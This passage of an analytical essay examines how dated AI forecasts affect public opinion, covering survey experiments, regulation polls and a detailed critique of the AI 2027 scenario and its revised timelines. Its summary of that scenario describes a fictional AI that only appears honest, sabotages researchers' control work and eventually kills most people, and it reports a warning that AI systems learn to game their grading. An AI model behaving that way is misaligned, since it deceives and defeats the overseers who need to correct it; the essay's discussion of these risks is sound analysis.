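The pessimistic statement clearly made more people want politicians to act, but it had much less effect on support for particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, although support for taxing robots differed clearly between readers of the pessimistic and optimistic statements. Menon and Zhang asked mostly about particular policies, which may partly explain why they found no change.

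Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise. Their figures support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles a warning, had no significant effect on whether people would sign.

The petitions were real and hosted on Change.org. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, and about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who said they would. The polling company did not allow a link to the petition until the end of the survey, so some people had probably lost interest by then. Among those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the drop of about three points applies only to what people said they would do.

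About two months later, the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the participants, and the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. With about 750 people in each group, the researchers would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had fully persisted, but they might have missed a smaller one. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys. People who forget a forecast within two months are unlikely to hold its author to account when the date passes, just as hardly anyone could have felt let down by the 2025 climate deadline. A false-alarm effect probably requires people to have heard the forecast many times.

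### What Menon and Zhang could not test

Menon and Zhang questioned each person once, immediately after they read the text. Nobody saw a date pass during the experiment, so it offers no evidence on how people treat a forecaster who has been wrong. The earliest of the three years, 2026, is almost over, and Menon and Zhang could question the same people again in January to compare those who read that date with everyone else. But most have probably forgotten a paragraph they read almost three years ago, so a better test would repeat the forecast several times before its date, under the name of a single source.

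The text also cited unspecified experts and gave no probability, so readers could not tell whether 2026 was a median forecast, a worst case or one person's guess. A version that said "a one in ten chance by 2026" might have seemed more believable but less frightening, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

AI has also changed since the experiment. Menon and Zhang's participants read about machines that could replace software engineers when most of them probably knew such systems only as fallible chatbots. Kestin and Soares point out that AI has since performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted, and has contributed new results in theoretical physics. A forecast of transformative AI two years away would presumably sound less far-fetched now. It is unclear whether it would also change more minds about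 policy, since people who already expect transformative AI soon have less to learn from a date.

No newer experiment seems to have varied the date of an AI forecast. An older survey, described in GovAI's *Trend across time*, randomly varied the period in a question about whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. This changed what people were asked to judge, not what experts told them. In December 2025, researchers at George Washington University registered a study that randomly assigns people in low- and middle-income countries to read about subjects such as job disruption, privacy or bias. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* (2025), the study will measure views on regulation, but the groups will not be given different dates.

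### What the public now expects, and when

Polls can at least show whether near dates have become easier to believe. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The institute, an advocacy group, first gave them a short description of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI". 49% thought expert-level AI would exist within two years, and 49% thought superhuman AI would exist within five.

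Those dates are much sooner than the ones Swedes gave a year earlier. Some of the difference comes from the questions rather than from a change of opinion. The Swedish question covered every type of job, including plumbing and nursing, and an AI could be expert at mental work without being able to do physical work. The Swedes also had to say first whether it would ever happen, whereas a poll question that describes superhuman AI and is about when it will arrive may encourage people to assume that it is coming. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that only half of its respondents had thought about the long-term effects of AI with some frequency. Many of the others probably made up a date on the spot.

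Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that 70% of 1,741 registered American voters in February 2026 expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different in the next five years. 43% expected the change to be for the worse and 25% for the better. These are probably shares of all voters, since they add up to nearly 70%. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, only 7% expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be very positive.

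People who use AI at work predict the nearest dates. In a survey that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched in April 2026, over 35% of respondents predicted that within a year AI would be able to do most of their work (Anthropic, *Economic Index June 2026 report*, 2026). They are not typical of the public, but they can judge AI best on their own jobs. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, named by 64% of respondents.

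### Has support for regulation risen with the nearer dates?

Surveys of public attitudes to AI are hard to compare because they asked different questions. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In late 2024, 64% of Battiston's control group, drawn from three countries, wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. A Quinnipiac University poll in April 2025 found that 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In a Future of Life Institute survey that autumn, 73% wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development, and only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".

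Differences in wording alone could produce the gentle rise that the figures seem to show since 2024. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that when likely voters were asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, support ran from 59% to 78%. The institute, which also favours regulation, put all eight questions to the same 1,007 people on 10 and 11 June 2026 (AI Policy Institute, *AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026), so the 19-point gap can't reflect a change in opinion. That gap is wider than the whole range of the earlier polls.

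A good deal of the support for regulation doesn't depend on a near date. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% wanted heavy regulation while 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, so at least 24% of adults wanted heavy regulation without expecting expert-level AI that soon. The support doesn't depend entirely on fear either. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, which seems to describe the Annenberg poll, reports that 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

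Someone who thinks companies should test a powerful product before selling it will think so whether the product arrives in 2026 or 2060. For that person, a nearer date is a reason for the government to act sooner, but none of the experiments asked people how soon they wanted it to act or what they would give up to make it act sooner. It is also easy to express support for such testing. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the summer of 2025, people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

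## AI 2027: a dated scenario whose authors moved the date

Menon and Zhang's participants read one paragraph that cited unnamed experts. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is more memorable. It is a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people during 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kills almost everyone a few years later. It was the first major release from the non-profit, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

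Kokotajlo already had a forecasting record. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he posted a scenario of the years to 2026 in which he predicted AI models that reason step by step, sweeping limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also made mistakes, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Anyone could compare his post with what happened, whereas Iben Browning's admirers had to take Browning's past successes on trust.

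### The story

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival about six months behind it. In 2025 people try AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and find them impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research, because each one speeds up work on the next. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster with the help of its model Agent-1. Late that year AI is taking some jobs, and 10,000 people protest against it in Washington.

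China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that does the work of the best programmers faster and at low cost. The company runs 200,000 copies, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need scarce computing power. By September Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

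Agent-4 is also untrustworthy. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and except in a few subjects where honesty could be checked, it could reward only the appearance of honesty. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work on controlling it, but the evidence is circumstantial. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times.

The story splits when a committee of officials and company managers has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending they keep using it because China is only two months behind. By December 2027 AI is much better than the best people at every mental task, and in mid-2030, once it no longer needs people, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. In the "slowdown" ending people remain in control.

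Even in the worse ending, the catastrophe comes in 2030. The year in the title is when AI passes human ability, much as "twelve years left" referred to a checkpoint that many people mistook for the end of the world. Inc made the same mistake in a headline saying that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027.

### Whose year was 2027?

For most of the time the team spent writing, at least one member thought 2027 was the median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but nobody did on the day of publication. Some newspapers took the title as a firm prediction, and some critics have overlooked the earlier view and said that nobody on the team thought 2027 was the median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted in January 2026, lists what Kokotajlo and Lifland said about AGI and when they said it. The project defines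 AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every mental task.

By the time *AI 2027* was published, no one on the team still had 2027 as their median for AGI. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022, and it was still 2027 when the team started its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, that he and others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

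The year 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, or most likely year. A hypothetical forecaster might give 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 18% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 45% to everything later. The mode would be 2027, but the median would be 2029, and there would be a 75% chance that the event comes after 2027.

A detailed story tends to describe the most likely outcome (the mode) because it leaves out surprises. The project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of slowing AI down. None is likely enough to go into the story, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one slows it down.

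The team disclosed all this at launch. Alexander's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and he explained that the team kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". The scenario's first footnote said that its authors' medians were somewhat later than the dates in the story. But the main text describes the events of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase refers only to how fast AI would improve once it could do most of a research engineer's job, and a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of when AI would reach that point.

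The AI 2027 team accepted an even-money bet with a sceptic, Diego Basch, that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Those terms are fair for someone whose median forecast is 2028, but they do little to back a prediction of 2027.

### Later, then sooner

The table shows each man's median forecast for AGI. The April 2026 entries are approximate, because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says only that both medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

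| | Apr 2025 | Jul–Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | end of 2029 | 2030 | Dec 2030 | mid-2029 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | Jan 2035 | mid-2033 |

In July 2025 Lifland moved his date later because the team had corrected errors in its model and because of new evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. In November Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave his forecast as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland moved his date again that month because of a rebuilt model.

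In April 2026 the project moved its dates closer, saying that AI had improved at programming faster than it expected. Much of its case rested on time horizons, a measure by the research group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, a judgment he based on being impressed by a new Anthropic model rather than on a measurement. At four months per doubling, that second change alone makes the date about six months earlier, roughly a third of the total shift.

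In its latest statement, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that it had moved its dates slightly earlier and was somewhat more confident in them. It had extrapolated three trends (time horizons, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers) and got similar answers. According to a reader who quoted the figures back to Kokotajlo, his median for AGI was November 2028, his mode had moved from 2027 to 2028, and he gave AGI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, down from 25%.

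Kokotajlo's median has changed often but stayed between 2027 and December 2030. It was 2029 in August 2021 and is late 2028 now. The forecast date was eight years away then and is two years away now, so it has not simply been pushed back as time passed. The leaders of the Montana sect explained each date after it had failed, while Kokotajlo's team changed its dates in advance, both earlier and later, and gave reasons that others could check.

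The project had never been clear about whether it was predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. In August it chose the second, which makes the forecasts harder to refute. This makes sense for a group that wants governments to act, and it avoids the preparedness paradox, in which a successful policy makes the warning look mistaken. But if AGI has not arrived by 2030, the team could attribute some of the delay to regulation, and nobody could say exactly how much.

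### How the story compares with December 2026

It is too early to say that the forecast missed, because 2027 has not begun, but AI 2027 also made many claims about 2025 and 2026. The August post estimates real progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. The project's April estimate was roughly 65%. The forecasters made these estimates themselves, but several of the scenario's claims are easy to check against other sources.

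| The scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: AI automates much coding | The project graded this as very accurate |
| Mid-2026: China merges its AI efforts and gives them priority | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about 6 months behind | About 7 months behind |
| Leading company earns $35 billion in 2026 | Anthropic earned about $33 billion in nine months |
| Stock market rises 30% in 2026 | Nasdaq up about 4% by 4 December |
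| By March 2027: 80% success on coding tasks that take people years | In November 2026: 50% success on tasks of up to 27 hours |

The revenue figure is calculated backward from Anthropic's securities filing, which Fortune reported. The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, which was up 144% from the first. AI 2027 was therefore too cautious about revenue, but it was too optimistic about the stock market. Xinhua reported the Nasdaq at 24,187 on 4 December, after an autumn sell-off in AI shares.

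The last row matters most for the date. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the post-2024 rate the scenario cited. But the scenario also assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking. At a steady 3.6 months, time horizons would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or around September 2028, and only at 50% reliability instead of 80%. This rough calculation supports Kokotajlo's present median much better than the 2027 in the title.

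The project also admitted that OpenBrain had better security in the story than the real companies have, because Anthropic and OpenAI cannot yet protect themselves from their own AI agents.

### Two objections to the model

Peter Johnson, a critic on Reddit, found that one version of the team's timeline model gave almost the same answer whatever the inputs. He said that under that model even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The physicist and blogger titotal criticised the same model at length in June 2025.

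The problem was the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Then infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the model has AI reaching any target time horizon in less than that. Starting from a time horizon of one hour, AI reaches 2,000 hours in about 27 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, it takes about 36 months, only nine months longer. If every doubling took four months, the shorter starting horizon would add almost four years.

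The project admitted that it had built this part of the model in a "quick-and-dirty way", but argued that such acceleration was a real possibility and that the formula was never meant to apply to a sloth. It also said it had relied more on a second method, which estimated the gaps between coding tests and real work. In July 2025 it corrected the forecast, which pushed the median back by 1.5 years. In December it replaced a graph on the scenario's website because it had made a mistake in generating the original curve. The critics had therefore found a real flaw that affected the date. But the flaw did little to weaken the claim that AGI might arrive soon, since Kokotajlo had reached a median of 2027 long before the model existed.

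Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, objected to the speed of events after the superhuman coder. AI 2027 estimated that going from there to superintelligence would take about 100 years of ordinary human research, but that AI would do it in about a year, a speed-up of some 250 times. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slow parts of a process limit how much the whole can speed up. If just 0.4% of the work could not go any faster, the whole would be only 250 times faster even if everything else took no time. With 5%, it would be 20 times faster.

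The project endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By that stage in the story, AI is better than the best researchers at everything they do, so no human tasks are left to hold it up. The remaining limit is computing power for experiments, and Greenblatt thought that choosing experiments better could get far more out of the same machines. His reply answers the objection about leftover tasks, but how much computing power would limit progress is an open question.

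Newman has since pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, AI research had so far sped up only 17% as much as the story predicted, and he considers this the most important number. The project replied in part that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, which makes progress since then look slower.

Nobody knows very well how much AI speeds up programmers today. The August post gives a simple model that assumes they now work at twice normal speed and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. In the model, companies could do without programmers once the speed reaches twenty times normal. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. But Anthropic's staff put the present speed-up at four times, while METR's study found between 1.04 and 1.2. Starting the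 model at four gives September 2027, and starting it at 1.1 gives autumn 2029, two years later.

### Attention, and what it may cost

According to the AI Futures Project, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The team appeared on shows as different as Glenn Beck's and the New York Times' *Hard Fork*, and spoke at Harvard and at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended the scenario. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, which is evidence that the scenario reached the White House but not that it changed anything there.

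Critics say the title attracted this attention at the expense of credibility the team would need later. The trouble started in November 2025, when Kokotajlo put the date at "around 2030". Some readers felt misled and called it disingenuous to use the modal year in the title. On 22 November the team added a note to the top of the scenario saying that it did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. In January 2026 the Guardian ran a headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories.

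The project replied that the newspapers had compared its old mode with its new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but counting from the title year gives a delay of more than three. The project conceded that the mistake was understandable, since it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

The AI 2027 team defends the title on the grounds that a scenario has to be set in some year, that 2027 was the most likely one, and that the team said so. Moving the story a year later would have taken a lot of work and changed none of its implications. Lifland has said that nobody explicitly chose the year to help the story spread, though he gave some weight to telling people that things could change very soon.

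This is a fair defence against the accusation of dishonesty but a weaker one against carelessness, because people repeat titles and not footnotes. The press had already favoured the high end of a range when it reported John McAfee's figure of five million infected computers. The team had spent a year on the scenario and could have guessed that its title would spread without its footnotes.

If 2027 passes without the forecast event, how much trust a listener should lose depends on how likely they thought the forecast made it. In the calculation used earlier for missed dates, a forecast of 23% by the end of 2027 would lower trust only from 50% to about 46%, while someone who had heard that the event was near-certain would lose most of their trust. Most people who know only the title probably took the forecast as closer to a certainty.

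### What people did because of the dates

A few people have arranged their lives around a near date, though the evidence is anecdotal. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote, "I expect to need the money sometime in the next 3 years," because he thought there was an even chance of AGI by then. Those three years end in February 2027, and his present median is almost two years later. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in August 2025 that he did not pay into a retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. The same month Forbes reported that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, though he was protesting the race to build superintelligence rather than warning of a particular year.

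Unlike the crowds who prepared for the Missouri earthquake, most of these people already worked on AI risk or were close to people who did. Journalists also look for the most striking cases, and nobody has counted how many others read the scenario and changed nothing. The students who avoided radiology are still the best evidence that an AI forecast can influence careers.

Someone who stops saving because of a dated forecast takes a larger risk than someone who stores water or, like some trainee radiologists, saves more. If the forecast is wrong by a few decades, the person who stopped saving could reach 65 without a pension.

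There is even less evidence that the scenario affected votes. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup, reported that voters' main priorities just before the November 2026 midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. No law is known to have passed because of the scenario, and its influence would be hard to separate from that of the incidents, job worries and lobbying that legislators were hearing about at the same time.

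### The forecast about the public

The team also predicted how people would respond to Gallup's regular poll, which asks Americans to say in their own words what the country's most important problem is. In the story, AI companies keep their models' most frightening abilities secret, and only 4% of people name AI in 2027, even after the models have become expert hackers. After the leak in October 2027, the figure jumps to 20%. The prediction therefore implies that secrecy, more than indifference, keeps concern low.

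A YouTube commentator thought this underestimated how angry people would be. The team replied that a problem's score on Gallup's question is hard to raise, even when the problem worries many people, and pointed out that climate change had scored 1% the month before. The team doubted that AI that can hack would worry people more than four times as much as climate change.

So far even 4% looks high. The forecasting site Metaculus reports in *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* that all answers about technology combined come to less than 0.5%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its biggest predictive error was about public concern, because the Gallup figure had not risen at all, and wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure.

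It probably should have. Gallup's question has people choose between AI and problems such as prices and immigration, so a person can be quite worried about AI and still name something else. Other measures have moved. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the past year, passing guns, abortion and climate change.

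The 96 forecasters on Metaculus expect a sharp change. They estimate 11.7% for January 2028, almost three times the team's figure, although their question also counts answers about computers and technology in general. If they are right, the public will become concerned about AI around the end of 2027.

### Warnings since

Newer forecasts have given later years or longer windows. The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in the summer of 2026. Part of the research behind it concerned policies that would slow AI down by limiting computing power.

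In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. His reason resembles the one in AI 2027, that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading.

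Christiano's window closes in November 2029, but "high risk" doesn't give a probability. The phrase is as open to interpretation as the "serious possibility" of Sherman Kent's analysts. If nothing happens by the end of 2029, someone who took Christiano to mean 20% should lose little trust in him, while someone who took him to mean 80% should lose most of it.

Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He still had a platform despite the failure of his radiology forecast, and Forbes Australia reported the two warnings together under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell". However, a respectful audience at a lecture series named after Hinton is not a good test of how the wider public responded, because the people there had chosen to come, as had those who heard Soares at Harvard.
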